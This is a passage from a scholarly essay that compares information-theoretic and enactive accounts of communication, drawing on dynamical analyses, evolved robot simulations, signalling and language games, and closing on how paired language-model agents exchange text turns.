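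Rick Dale, Fusaroli and two colleagues, who favour the dynamical approach, conceded in a 2013 review that it has few explicit models and that there can be no interaction without things that interact. The second point is easy to overlook in the statistics, because a pattern in a pair's joint speech could come from each person's separate habits, or from two people changing each other so much that an observer could learn little about the conversation from their habits elsewhere.

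To tell these apart, researchers would need to observe each person with several partners. They could use Anna's conversations with five people to estimate how she responds to hesitation, confidence or silence, do the same for Ben, and then predict how the two will talk to each other. If a good model of both people's habits, including how quickly each adapts, kept failing for particular pairs, that would be evidence that something in how those pairs talk does not come from the individuals. The Danish participants and the American students each talked with only one partner, so their conversations can't show whether such a model would fail.

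## Does the critique reach information theory itself?

Fusaroli and Tylén argue that a good conversation is a joint organisation of two people, yet they use Shannon's entropy as one measure of it. They evidently think one can reject the code model and keep the mathematics. In 2015 Randall Beer and Paul Williams analysed the same simulated agent with both information theory and dynamical systems theory to examine how well the two approaches fit together.

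### One agent, two analyses

In the task described in Beer's *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, two objects of different sizes fall towards the agent, one after the other. The agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise, so some trace of the first object's size has to last until the second arrives. A program varied the agents' simulated nervous systems over many generations and favoured the versions that did best, so nobody designed the method they use.

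For the first analysis, Beer and Williams compared trials with objects of different sizes. They calculated how much each neuron's activity at each moment reduced uncertainty about the size of the first object. This let them follow the information through the nervous system and find which neurons still carried it after the first object was gone. While the second object fell, one neuron came to carry information about which object was larger.

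For the second analysis, they treated the activity of all the neurons as a single state that traces a path over time. The agent's input changes constantly as the object falls, so they froze the input at each moment and worked out which states, called attractors, the agent would settle into if the input stayed constant. Early in the second object's fall, every path heads for the same attractor. Later there are two attractors, and the paths that end in catching separate from those that end in avoiding.

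The neuron carried the most information about relative size when these two groups of paths were furthest apart. The equation used earlier for how Ben takes a remark, dx/dt = k + x − x³, shows why such results should agree. If k = 0 and x is equally likely to start on the positive or the negative side, x settles at 1 or −1, so its final value carries one bit about which side it started on. If k then rises to 0.5, the negative attractor disappears, x settles at about 1.19 wherever it started, and the bit is lost. Information theory measures how much the system retains, and the dynamics explain why.

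The two descriptions still differ, because a path belongs to a single trial and mutual information to a whole set of trials. If the first object had been the same size every time, no neuron could have carried any information about its size, although the agent would have behaved exactly as before in each of those trials. An enactivist can fairly say that these bits exist for the observer who chose the trials and not for the agent. That is compatible with the descriptive claim that information measures can describe communication. Beer calls the two theories "distinct mathematical lenses" and thinks researchers should ask how their explanations connect, not which is right.

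### Which way the influence runs

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show whether Anna is following Ben or Ben is following Anna. Researchers who study interacting systems often use a directed measure, transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, write it as

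T(Y→X) = I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ).

This is how much knowing Y now reduces uncertainty about X at the next step, for an observer who already knows X now.

Suppose Anna steps left or right at random every second, and Ben copies her previous step nine times out of ten. Her last step helps predict his next one, but his own last step does not. The transfer entropy from Anna to Ben is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits per step, which is also the capacity of Shannon's noisy binary channel with a 10% error rate. From Ben to Anna it is zero. Ben is not decoding anything, because Anna's steps have no content for him to recover. The formula contains only the probabilities of states, so a researcher can apply it to two people without assuming that either encodes a message.

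The measure allows for Maturana's point that a receiver's own state shapes its response. Taking Ben's present state as known reveals an influence that mutual information can miss, just as knowing which code a flatmate had learned for the fridge magnet does.

The word "transfer" can also mislead because transfer entropy measures prediction, which often goes with influence but is not the same thing. If Anna copies a drummer one beat late and Ben copies the same drummer two beats late, Anna's steps predict Ben's perfectly, and the transfer entropy from her to him is one bit even if they have never noticed each other. If the two sway left and right in perfect unison, each person's next move already follows from their own last one, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions, even if each would drift off the beat without the other.

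### Information that matters to a system

None of these measures separates the bits that matter to Ben from the bits that don't. Kolchinsky and Wolpert try to do so for any physical system by defining semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that is causally necessary for it to go on existing. To find it, a researcher imagines scrambling the correlations between the system and its surroundings and asks whether the system would then be less able to go on existing.

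A rock does no worse if it is moved to a different field. A hurricane would also do no worse, at least for an hour, if it were moved to another place with a warm sea and cool air. A bird that has hidden food for the winter does much worse in a strange forest, because its memories no longer match where food is hidden.

They also simulate a simple agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the agent knows which, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information about the food. But it can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't need to tell the three middle places apart. What it needs to know is whether the food is at the left end, near the middle or at the right end, which have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. That takes

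0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.6 log₂(5/3) + 0.2 log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the other 0.95 bits meaningless, since scrambling them would cost the agent nothing.

This comes close to the enactive idea of sense-making, in which things have meaning for an organism because of how they affect its continued existence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert draw on research into self-maintaining agents, including work by enactivists, and unlike Millikan, they don't appeal to an organism's ancestors. On their account, a bacterium assembled by chance would have semantic information about sugar as soon as it began to swim towards the sugar.

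The definition has trouble meeting the enactive requirement that the stake belong to the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure a system's continued existence by how low the entropy of its states is, since living things can occupy only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their matter. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses this measure, though they think it may be possible to derive one from the system's own dynamics. They also note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a person who turned into a rhinoceros might count as having survived.

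Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that semantic information can be mistaken, because a system may use it in a way that harms the system. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away. But that bacterium senses the food's location correctly, and its mistake is in how it responds. And a false rumour that keeps people away from a dangerous river may save their lives. Usefulness for survival is therefore not the same as truth, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition doesn't explain how covariation becomes content, the problem that Hutto and Myin raised.

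The definition suits bacteria better than human conversation. Whether Ben takes "This soup needs salt" as a request makes almost no difference to whether anyone survives, so by this definition nearly all the information in the remark is meaningless. A researcher could apply the definition to a different system, such as the conversation itself, and ask which bits keep it going. But this faces the same objection as the enactive idea of autonomous encounters, that nothing is good or bad for a conversation.

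Kolchinsky and Wolpert show that a theory built on Shannon's measures can take account of what a receiver needs, although Shannon's own theory did not.

### Two birds and one song

Active inference, which has also been used to reinterpret Watt's governor, is the most ambitious attempt to combine inference with dynamics. *A Duet for one* (Friston and Frith, 2015) applies it to communication by simulating two songbirds.

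Each simulated bird continually predicts what it will hear and feel, and it can reduce its errors by revising its expectations, which is perception, or by making the prediction come true, which is action. The two can conflict, because a bird that predicts it is singing but senses that it is still silent could drop the prediction and never start. To sing, it has to give less weight to what it senses of its own singing, so it can't listen properly at the same time. Friston and Frith derive turn-taking from this conflict, and in their simulations each bird listens for two seconds and then sings for two.

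If each bird's sensations come from the other, each seems to need a model of the other, which must include the other's model of it, and so on. Ann and Bob faced a similar regress over the film at the Roxy. Friston and Frith answer that two birds with the same model of how a song goes can each use it for both singers. Neither bird has to know that the other shares its model. The birds' internal states then become predictable from each other, which Friston and Frith compare to pendulum clocks falling into step when hung from the same beam.

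*Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (Friston and Frith, 2015) then considers how the models come to be alike. Two birds start with different settings for how strongly a slow process shapes their fast chirps. Each adjusts its setting to reduce its errors while listening to the other, and the settings converge. This is close to what Maturana called conversation, as opposed to "trivial" communication.

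On this account, the birds are coupled dynamical systems that also make inferences, so neither side in the debate has to give up its vocabulary. Friston and Frith describe communication as "inherently embodied and enactivist in nature". But they don't present the simulation as a meaningful model of language. The songs have no meaning, so when the birds fail to predict each other, they aren't misunderstanding each other as Anna and Ben can.

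Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020), in *A World Unto Itself*, extend active inference to human communication. According to Tison and Poirier (2021), in *Active Inference and Cooperative Communication*, Vasil and colleagues hold that cooperative communication functions to align people's mental states, and that evolution has given people a prior belief that favours actions that do this. This view is related to the constitutive claim, that success consists in the hearer ending up with the speaker's content.

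Tison and Poirier use the same mathematics but reject the alignment account, arguing that it neglects the purpose of communication, which is acting together. On their view, communication guides cooperation by changing people's shared affordances. Anna's remark about the soup would work by making the salt shaker something for Ben to pass, not by giving him a copy of her belief. Since active inference can accommodate both accounts, it doesn't settle whether communication consists in alignment.

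### Steady states and histories

Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Beer objected in 2022 to attempts to merge enactivism with the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference. According to that principle, anything that persists can be described as keeping its states within an expected range. The mathematics assumes that the system settles into a steady state, in which its condition keeps changing but the probability of finding it in any given condition stays the same.

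Di Paolo and his co-authors argue that living things have histories that the steady-state assumption excludes. When someone learns to drive, the range of things they can do changes, and so do the probabilities. A defender might treat a whole lifetime as one steady state with many phases, but then every new activity would be part of a fixed routine. Assuming steady states only for short periods would leave out the transitions between them, which interest enactivists most. Di Paolo and his co-authors therefore call the two theories incompatible as they stand.

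A second objection concerns the Markov blanket, the set of variables through which the inside and outside of a system affect each other. Given the state of the blanket, knowing the outside adds no information about the inside. Some of the theory's supporters treat the blanket as the statistical counterpart of operational closure, the enactivist idea that a network's processes sustain one another. Di Paolo and his co-authors reply that much of the world affects a body without passing through anything like a sense organ. Radiation damages cells directly, and an astronaut's bones thin in weightlessness without any signal reaching them. This objection depends on where one draws the line between inside and outside, so they consider it a challenge rather than an incompatibility. They also suspect, but do not fully argue, that blankets would make it hard to explain how people transform each other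 in participatory sense-making.

These objections count more against the free energy principle as a theory of all life than against the two simulated birds. Di Paolo and his co-authors accept that its methods can be useful in particular cases, and they count a change of parameters that reshapes a system's attractors as a historical change. The birds' learning changes a parameter of this kind, since a higher setting produces a different kind of song. An enactivist can answer that the programmers fixed the range of possible songs in advance, whereas people invent actions that nobody had listed.

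*Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* takes a middle position. It explains how people understand each other through shared activity and culture, but keeps active inference as a tool for studying the dynamics, on the grounds that the theory allows people to bring about one another's states.

The argument from history also limits ordinary information measures. To calculate bits, an observer needs a list of possible states and a probability for each. In the game of charades, the gesture for "window" wasn't on anyone's list until the players made it up. The observer can add it afterwards, but the number then describes a situation that no player was in at the start. The probabilities are a similar problem, because an observer who estimates them from a long conversation assumes that its early and late parts are alike, and they aren't if the partners are changing each other. Comparing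 many pairs at the same stage avoids that assumption, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert do with populations of birds and rocks, but the result then describes the population and not Anna and Ben. These are reasons to choose the list and the sample with care, and they apply to any statistical description of people who learn, including the dynamical ones.

### Messages nobody can answer

Many messages that allow no interaction are easy to understand, which would be surprising if meaning takes shape in interaction. Suppose Anna reads a ten-digit phone number onto Ben's answering machine. If all numbers are equally likely, he gets 10 log₂ 10 ≈ 33 bits. The content was settled before she spoke, and the message succeeds only if he ends up with the same ten digits. Face to face, she might pause after each group of digits and he might repeat it back, but this would only protect the number from error.

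A letter from someone who has died allows no further exchange. Suppose Anna opens a letter her landlord wrote years ago, before he died, saying that the spare key is in the third of eight jars. Nothing she does can now affect what he meant, yet she can misread the letter and look in the wrong jar. A new tenant who had never met him could find the key just as easily, so her success doesn't depend on her earlier dealings with him, even though De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition of coordination includes systems that were coupled in the past. The letter may also mean something to Anna that it wouldn't mean to the new tenant. A phrase she would have found curt at the time may now seem affectionate. Enactivists are well placed to explain that change, because it depends on what has mattered to her since, but it doesn't affect which jar he meant.

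A recorded lecture is a harder case still, because understanding it takes more than copying digits or finding a jar. Adults learn a good deal from recordings, although a recording can't respond to them. De Jaegher and Di Paolo define social interaction as a coupling that at least two autonomous agents regulate. Students may pause a recording, rewind it and argue with it, but this isn't social interaction under that definition because the recording doesn't regulate the coupling.

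The better enactive answer is that all three cases depend on practices that people built by interacting. Anna and Ben learned to count with other people, and the landlord learned what letters are for by exchanging them. Two steps in Cuffari and colleagues' account of language, familiar genres and self-directed talk, also apply here. A student who stops a recording to ask "But why?" uses a skill that grew out of talking to others. Raczaszek-Leonardi's distinction between wild and tame symbols fits too, since digits are among the tamest symbols.

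This answer is plausible, but it concedes a lot by moving the role of interaction from the particular exchange to the history behind it. Someone may need a teacher to learn to swim and still swim alone later. An enactivist can insist on a closer tie, because a community's continuing practice is part of what makes "seven" mean seven, not just the reason people came to know it. But defenders of the code model can agree that communities maintain codes as conventions. They need only show that two people who share a convention can use it to pass on particular content without working it out together, as happens with the letter. Maturana had already granted something like this when he called communication trivial once sender and receiver match. The word "trivial" is misleading for adults, who learn much of what they know from books and recordings by people they will never meet.

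The critique therefore leaves the descriptive claim almost unchanged. Information measures apply to coupled agents, wordless coordination and conversation, provided the observer can specify the possible states and doesn't mistake bits for meanings.

The mechanistic claim, that communication works by encoding and decoding, still holds for part of communication. It explains the phone number well and some of what happens with the letter, but it explains Ben's response to the soup poorly, because the words alone are not enough to account for it.

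The constitutive claim holds when the speaker has decided beforehand what to convey, as in the three one-way cases and many ordinary reports and instructions. It fails as a definition of all successful communication if people sometimes communicate successfully before either has decided what they mean. The engagement gift is the most convincing example of this so far, though it depends on an interpretation of what the two women had in mind.

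## What have simulations of simple coupled agents shown?

Researchers can record a simulated agent's internal state at every moment, which they cannot do with a person. They can also cut the agent off from its partner or replace the partner with a recording. Enactive and dynamical theorists have used such agents to argue that two individuals can do together what neither could do alone.

### Evolving a nervous system

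Most of these agents come from *evolutionary robotics*. The researcher chooses a body, a task and a way of scoring performance, and a program searches for most of the nervous system's settings. The program starts with a population of agents with random settings, tests each one, makes slightly altered copies of those that score best, and repeats the testing and copying for hundreds of generations. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007), in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, value the method because it often finds solutions that a human designer would not think of. The same method produced Beer and Williams's agent, which catches some falling objects and avoids others.

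The usual nervous system is a *continuous-time recurrent neural network*, a set of simulated neurons that influence one another without pause:

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here sᵢ is the state of neuron i, comparable to a nerve cell's voltage. The term −sᵢ makes the state decay towards zero, and τᵢ sets how slowly it changes. The function σ turns a neuron's state into a firing rate between 0 and 1, and the bias θⱼ shifts the level at which neuron j becomes active. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and is negative if j inhibits i. Iᵢ is the input from the agent's sensors.

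### Why one neuron cannot oscillate alone

A network of one neuron has a single equation:

τ ds/dt = −s + wσ(s + θ) + I.

If I is constant, the value of s alone determines how fast and in which direction s changes. Suppose s is rising as it passes 0.5. To oscillate, it would have to fall back through 0.5, but the equation always makes s rise at that value. So s can only move in one direction until it settles.

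Two such neurons can oscillate if they affect each other. Suppose that both have τ = 1 and excite themselves with a strength of 4.5, that the second excites the first with a strength of 1, and that the first inhibits the second equally strongly. With biases of −2.75 and −1.75, they have one balance point, where both fire at half their maximum rate. If x and y are the two neurons' distances from that point, then close to it

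dx/dt ≈ 0.125x + 0.25y

dy/dt ≈ 0.125y − 0.25x.

With y fixed at 0, x moves away from balance in one direction and settles about 1.24 away. When both can change, a high x lowers y, a low y then lowers x, a low x lets y rise, and a high y raises x again. The pair cycles indefinitely, at first taking about 25 units of time per cycle. The first neuron can rise through x = 0 on one pass and fall through it on the next, because y is positive the first time and negative the second.

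### Two agents that hear each other

Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, simulated a pair of agents to use this fact in a philosophical argument. Each agent has a round body with a motor on either side and two sound sensors. It emits a constant sound that fades with distance. The score depended on how quickly two identical agents approached each other and how well they stayed close, over ten trials from random starting positions.

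Froese and colleagues began with three neurons per agent. Once the agents could find each other, the researchers disconnected one neuron and evolved the agents further to restore their performance, then did the same with another neuron. They were surprised that agents with a single neuron could still do the task. The neuron drives one motor while the other motor turns at a constant speed, so the agents spiral towards each other and bump together repeatedly.

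During an encounter, each agent's neuron rises and falls in a pattern that never quite repeats. When Froese and colleagues cut the neuron off from its input, it quickly settled at a constant value. They also measured the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which a tiny difference between two runs grows, or shrinks if the exponent is negative. It was 0.091 for the coupled neuron, so a tiny difference would grow tenfold in about 25 units of time, and −0.414 for the isolated one, so a difference would shrink to a tenth in under six. When a system follows fixed rules and never repeats, growing differences are a sign of chaos. A smooth system needs at least two changing quantities to oscillate and at least three to be chaotic, so the isolated neuron, which has only one, can do neither.

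The agents' bodies also matter. When Froese and colleagues let the agents pass through each other, the agents came to rest with their centres in the same place, and the activity of both neurons settled.

### Is the partner part of the agent's mind?

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a person's mind can extend into things outside the body, such as a notebook. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that something can be coupled to a mind and affect it without being part of it. Critics of the extended mind use the term *coupling-constitution fallacy* for the inference that something is part of a mind because it is coupled to it. The same problem arises in interpreting the touch-only experiments, where the interaction might have been part of recognising someone or might only have helped.

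Froese and colleagues reply that their neuron shows activity it could not produce in isolation, so the explanation has to include the other agent, both bodies and the space between them. A critic could object that the partner merely supplies an outside signal, like the regular wave Beer had already used to make a two-neuron network chaotic. Froese and colleagues agree that the wave is not part of Beer's network, because it would be the same if the network did not exist. They count a process as part of a system only if it both enables and depends on other processes in the system, which is the enactive idea of operational closure. Their agents meet this condition because the input a neuron receives depends on where its own earlier activity has moved the two bodies. They conclude that the coupling partly constitutes the neuron's extra complexity.

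The natural reply is that each part still has its own equation. Coupling changes a neuron's input I but not its τ, w or θ. Researchers routinely analyse nonlinearly coupled systems by decomposing them, although Froese and colleagues quote the philosopher Anthony Chemero, who holds that an agent and an environment coupled in this way form a "nondecomposable system". For example, Severino, Winkler and Barwich (2025), in *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions*, describe two agents in a touch task as one system of eight variables and then split it into two circuits of four, each with three neurons and a sensor. They study one circuit by fixing its sensor at one value after another, and then follow the circuit's state as the real input changes.

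Calling a pair's behaviour "interaction-dominant" usually implies both that it is not the sum of what the agents do alone and that it cannot be predicted from how each agent works. Only the first is true here. The behaviour is not a sum, since two constant values do not add up to an oscillation. For people, the question about prediction was whether Anna's and Ben's habits, including how each adapts, would be enough to predict their conversation. The equivalent information is enough for these agents, because anyone who knows both agents' equations and the physics of sound and collisions can calculate what the pair will do.

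It also doesn't follow that the partner is part of the neuron's activity. The Moon cannot orbit anything by itself, but that makes the Earth part of the orbiting system, not part of the Moon. If a researcher records the input a neuron receives during an encounter and later replays it to the same neuron, with no partner and from the same starting state, the neuron will do exactly what it did before, because the partner appears in its equation only through the input term I. This matched comparison would be very hard to arrange with people.

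An enactivist can answer that the recording exists only because there was an encounter, and that cognition is the activity of the whole loop, not of the neuron. This is consistent, but Froese and colleagues wanted to convince critics who start from the brain, and for those critics the replay shows that the partner is only a cause of the neuron's activity. The model also does not show that anything in the loop is cognition. It does count against the view that an agent's internal activity can be understood by studying the agent alone.

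### Does a responsive partner add anything?

Froese and colleagues found one solution and did not search for others, so they could not say how typical it was. Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019), in *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, ran evolution 100 times on pairs of agents with two inner neurons each, which could also vary the loudness of their sound. They scored the agents on the entropy of their neural activity, a measure of how varied it was, and did not reward any particular behaviour. The pairs still consistently evolved to move towards and away from each other in a coordinated way. Their neural activity was more varied than that of agents evolved alone for the same score. It became less varied than that of the agents evolved alone when the researchers switched off the interacting agents' sensors, so the interacting agents were not more complex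 in themselves.

Candadai and colleagues then replaced one partner with a "ghost" that replayed that partner's movements from an earlier trial and did not respond to the live agent. In most cases the live agent's neural activity became less varied. In one pair, the agents had scored 0.76 and 0.88 on a normalised scale of this variety when interacting with each other, and the live agent's score fell to 0.47 with a ghost.

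If a simulation contains no noise, a live agent that starts exactly as it did before will repeat the original trial, for the reason given above. The loss must therefore come from a difference from the recorded trial, such as a new starting position. A responsive partner, unlike a recording, can adjust to such differences. This is a benefit of interaction, but a more modest one than adding something to the agent's activity at every moment.

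The entropy score also limits the result, because random flickering scores high too and the agents did not have to do anything useful with their varied activity. In *Shrunken Social Brains?* (2021), agents with two neurons that evolved while interacting with others had activity with more independent dimensions than isolated agents with three neurons. This suggests that interaction could make up for a smaller nervous system, though having more dimensions does not in itself mean that an agent thinks better.

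### Signals that are also movements

The 2013 model simplified an earlier one in which agents controlled their own sounds. In that model, described in *Behavioural coordination, structural congruence and entrainment*, Di Paolo (2000) evolved pairs of agents that had to find each other by noisy sound and stay together. Each agent had to tell its partner's sound from its own and time its sounds to minimize interference. In the most common solution, the agents made rhythmic sounds that came to alternate, much as people take turns.

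Di Paolo then put single agents near beacons that reproduced the sound patterns of interacting agents. The agents did not coordinate with the beacons, so hearing the right pattern was not enough without a period in which each agent disturbed and adjusted to the other. He also found that an agent's sounds helped to organise its own movement. This made it hard to tell which parts of its behaviour were signals to its partner, and the code model requires signals that an observer can identify.

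Quinn (2001) built the model in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* to address a problem with earlier simulations of how communication began, which had given agents special signals and special sensors for receiving them. He objected that neither the signals nor the responses to them are useful without the other, so these models could not explain why either would evolve. Biologists usually explain this by supposing that the signal or the response first had another use. For example, males of one water mite species court by vibrating the water, and one hypothesis is that females already responded to vibrations because doing so helped them locate prey.

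Quinn's agents were simulated wheeled robots with sensors that detect objects up to about five centimetres away. Two of them had to travel 25 centimetres in ten seconds without colliding or losing sensor contact. This is hard because the sensors don't show which way the other robot is facing, and two robots that both lead will lose each other. In 27 of 30 evolutionary runs, the robots solved the task with one leading and the other following, although all the robots in a successful population were alike and nothing had assigned the roles.

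In the run that Quinn analysed in detail, both robots turn on the spot until they face each other. The first to finish turning moves close to its partner and hovers, edging back and forth. The partner, still turning, now detects something very near with a sensor on its left. If that sensor stays at or near its maximum for three steps in a row, a neuron fires that makes the partner reverse, and the hovering robot follows it. A robot that finishes turning without detecting anything so close moves forward and hovers instead.

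This routine evolved from behaviour that had nothing to do with signalling. At about generation 20, robots drove in straight lines. By generation 100 they avoided collisions better, but pairs that met head-on got stuck in front of each other. Around generation 110, some robots began to back away when something stayed close for a while, and their partners, no longer blocked, drove on and so followed them. Later generations became better at producing and using such meetings.

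Quinn's result supports Maturana's argument that communication cannot have begun with an agreed code, and it shows one way a code can arise without prior agreement. It gives less support to the idea that codes are unnecessary, because the evolved routine works much like a code. Close approach reliably makes the partner lead, and selection shaped both the approach and the response, which is all Millikan requires for a signal to have content. Even so, neither robot has a role to announce before they meet, because the roles depend on which robot happens to face the other first.

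### Simulated players on a line

Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka simulated the touch-only experiment, including its fixed object and the "shadow" that copies the partner's movements. At first, the simulated agents evolved to stop at whatever they touched. They evolved to keep moving back and forth over objects, as people do, only after the researchers added a short delay between touching something and sensing it.

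These agents quickly learned to avoid the shadow, because it moves away. They had more trouble with the fixed object, since an agent that keeps turning back to it gets much the same rhythm of touches as one that keeps meeting a partner who also turns back. They came to tell the two apart by the length of each touch. Partners who cross in opposite directions at equal speeds pass each other in half the time that either would take to pass a fixed object of the same size, so the partner seems half as wide. Di Paolo and colleagues confirmed that the agents relied on this difference by shrinking the fixed object, which the agents then mistook for a partner. The partner seems smaller only while the two move in opposite directions, so the two agents together produce the cue that each relies on.

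From the model, Di Paolo and colleagues predicted that people with a longer delay between sensing and moving would make wider sweeps around an object, and that the total time someone had spent touching an object would help predict whether they dismissed it as fixed. They also noted that in the existing data, people had touched the fixed object about twice as often as the shadow, although the fixed object rarely fooled them. They stressed that the agents "are not models of humans" and that people probably use other strategies.

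A second simulation was closer to the video experiments with mothers and babies. One agent gained points by meeting a live partner and lost them by staying with a recording of that partner. The agents began in much the same way in both cases. With a live partner, the two agents corrected small errors from sensor noise by adjusting to each other. With a recording, the errors built up until the agent lost contact and moved away.

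This weakens the inference that a baby who turns away from a recording must have a mental mechanism for detecting whether others respond. But these agents were selected for leaving recordings, and two-month-old babies presumably had no comparable training. The babies also became distressed, which the model does not simulate.

Later work changed some of these conclusions. Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo (2024), in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction among Evolved Model Agents*, evolved agents that did the task without any sensory delay, as they had in earlier work, and they think it unlikely that people need one. Longer delays may still widen people's sweeps, but the task is possible without a delay. An evolutionary search that fails to find such agents doesn't show that they are impossible, because the search may have been too short or badly set up.

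Merritt and colleagues also found that many successful agents used the shadow or the fixed object as a clue to where the partner was. They therefore evolved new agents in three settings, two of which left out one of these objects, and then tested them from 36,000 starting positions. Of 300 evolved networks, 26 passed.

In earlier studies, partners were usually exact copies of each other. Merritt and colleagues paired different agents and scored them on a scale where 0.5 meant they found each other no more often than chance and 1 meant they succeeded reliably. Agents with three neurons averaged 0.78 and those with four averaged 0.84, but most pairs either did well or failed, and the similarity of the two networks did not clearly predict which. The researchers also gave one agent a decoy that swung back and forth at a fixed rate and could not respond. At many settings the decoy fooled the agent,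 which kept crossing it. At least in this agent, finding partners reliably did not depend on being able to detect a response.

Severino, Winkler and Barwich ran 1,000 evolutionary searches, kept the 111 networks that passed similar tests, and then sped up or slowed down one partner. On average, the agents coped until the partner was about ten times faster or slower than they were. Beyond that, they mistook slow partners for the fixed object and fast ones for something like the shadow.

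*Social contingency in embodied neural networks relies on co-constructed dynamical mechanisms* (Severino, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) identifies features shared by 111 robust networks. The agents used four strategies and switched between them depending on their own recent history and their partner's strategy. In every network, the timing of touches distinguished a partner from other things, and the network kept an encounter stable only if this cue was present. The result partly supports both sides of the dispute about the human experiments. The pair has to produce the cue, as enactivists hold, but each agent needs its own mechanism that is sensitive to it, as their critics insist.

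### Games with a channel and a topic

Other simulations start from the assumptions that Quinn avoided. In a *signalling game*, introduced by the philosopher David Lewis in *Convention* (1969), a sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both do well if the act suits the state. For example, Anna puts a red or green magnet on the fridge to show her flatmate whether to buy milk. Either colour would work equally well for "no milk", so the two need some way of settling on a code.

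Learning from success can do it. Suppose that each player starts with one ticket for each option in each situation, draws a ticket at random, and adds another of the same kind after a success. The milk has run out, Anna happens to put up red, and the flatmate happens to buy milk. The next time the milk runs out, Anna will choose red with a probability of 2/3, and the flatmate will buy milk on seeing red with a probability of 2/3, so they succeed with a probability of

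2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or about 61%.

When there is milk, their chances fall from 50% to 42%, because red is now misleading and green has no settled use. Any success with green will start to give it one.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Luc Steels pioneered *language games*, which extend the idea to whole populations and to meanings that agents form themselves. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) describes a recent version with ten agents that begin without words or concepts. In each game, two agents, a speaker and a listener, see three to ten objects through 20 sensors that measure properties such as colour and width. The program tells the speaker which object is the topic. The speaker says its best word for that object, or invents one, and the listener points to the object that fits the word best.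 The speaker then says whether the choice was right and points to the topic. Both agents strengthen or weaken the words they used and adjust the concepts attached to them. The agents succeeded about 90% of the time after 50,000 games and 99.5% of the time after a million.

Each agent builds its concepts from its own experience and never sees another's. A more elaborate version of the experiment works even when agents have different sensors. Communication by code therefore does not require both parties to have identical meanings, which weakens the enactivist argument that meaning depends too much on the individual to be shared. The game is also a partial answer to Maturana's claim that people cannot agree on what words denote without already communicating. The agents reach agreement without prior words, but they can already point, take turns and understand each other's pointing. In people,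 these are forms of communication that themselves need explaining.

Such games can test how quickly a population reaches a shared code, or what happens to that code when the agents' senses differ. But they cannot test whether communication consists in transmitting fixed content, because that assumption is built into the rules. The agents have a separate channel for words, the topic is fixed before anyone speaks, and an exchange succeeds when the listener identifies the topic.

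Researchers can use evolved agents such as Quinn's to test whether coordination needs a separate channel or an assigned message. The researcher still sets a standard by deciding what earns points, but a score for travelling together doesn't specify how the agents should do it. However, these agents have nothing to talk about. A robot that backs away from a close partner cannot report a past event, such as a landlord's death in March, or be wrong about when it happened.

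In both families, a working model shows that something is possible. It can refute a claim that agents *must* have an innate detector of responsiveness, or *must* share a dictionary before they can talk, but it cannot show that people do without either. To show that, a model has to predict something about people that rival theories do not. The cooperative touch experiments in Tokyo followed the right procedure, because Froese and colleagues took one of their hypotheses from a simulation and then tested it on human pairs.

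The engagement gift would be hard to simulate in either way. The friend who raises her palm has words, customs and a history to draw on, like an agent in a language game, but she may not have decided how seriously she is refusing. A language game could come closer to her case if the speaker began with two possible topics and no preference between them, and the listener's response could settle which one the word referred to. The score would then have to reward the pair for reaching a topic they could both go on using, because no topic would be fixed in advance to check the answer against.

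## Do language-model agents interact as these theories describe?

Evolved robots cannot discuss anything, and the agents in language games can only name the objects in front of them. Agents built on large language models can discuss anything that people write about, and researchers now pair them to simulate human conversation. A pair can produce pages of fluent dialogue, but each agent affects the other only through the text they exchange.

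### How two agents take turns

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. Training sets the network's *weights*, the strengths of its connections, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

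When two language-model agents converse, a program keeps the transcript. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which fifty turns take fifty separate queries. Each query contains a description of the speaker, instructions and the conversation so far. The model returns one turn, which the program adds to the transcript. Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale (*Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics*, 2025) also relabel the transcript for each speaker, so that each agent receives its own earlier turns as the assistant's and its partner's as the user's.

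Text exchange between agents is closer to the code model's channel than anything people do face to face. Each message is complete before it is sent, every character arrives, and nothing else gets through. An agent that receives "This soup needs salt" gets no tone of voice and no glance at the shaker. On the video line, a pause led a speaker to weaken her praise, but a text agent receives the same text whether the reply took ten seconds or a tenth of a second. Two agents that run the same model also have identical weights, so they seem to meet Shannon's condition that both ends know the code, and to meet it better than any two people could.

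Exchanges between text agents resemble Shannon's model only up to the receiving end. Shannon's decoder has to reconstruct the message, whereas a text agent already has the message and has to produce a continuation. Nothing in the procedure compares the second agent's internal state with the first's. The channel therefore fits the code model, but encoding and decoding may or may not describe what happens inside the agents.

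The exchange also depends on its own past, because the transcript grows. If hₜ is the transcript after t turns, the next turn y has the probability

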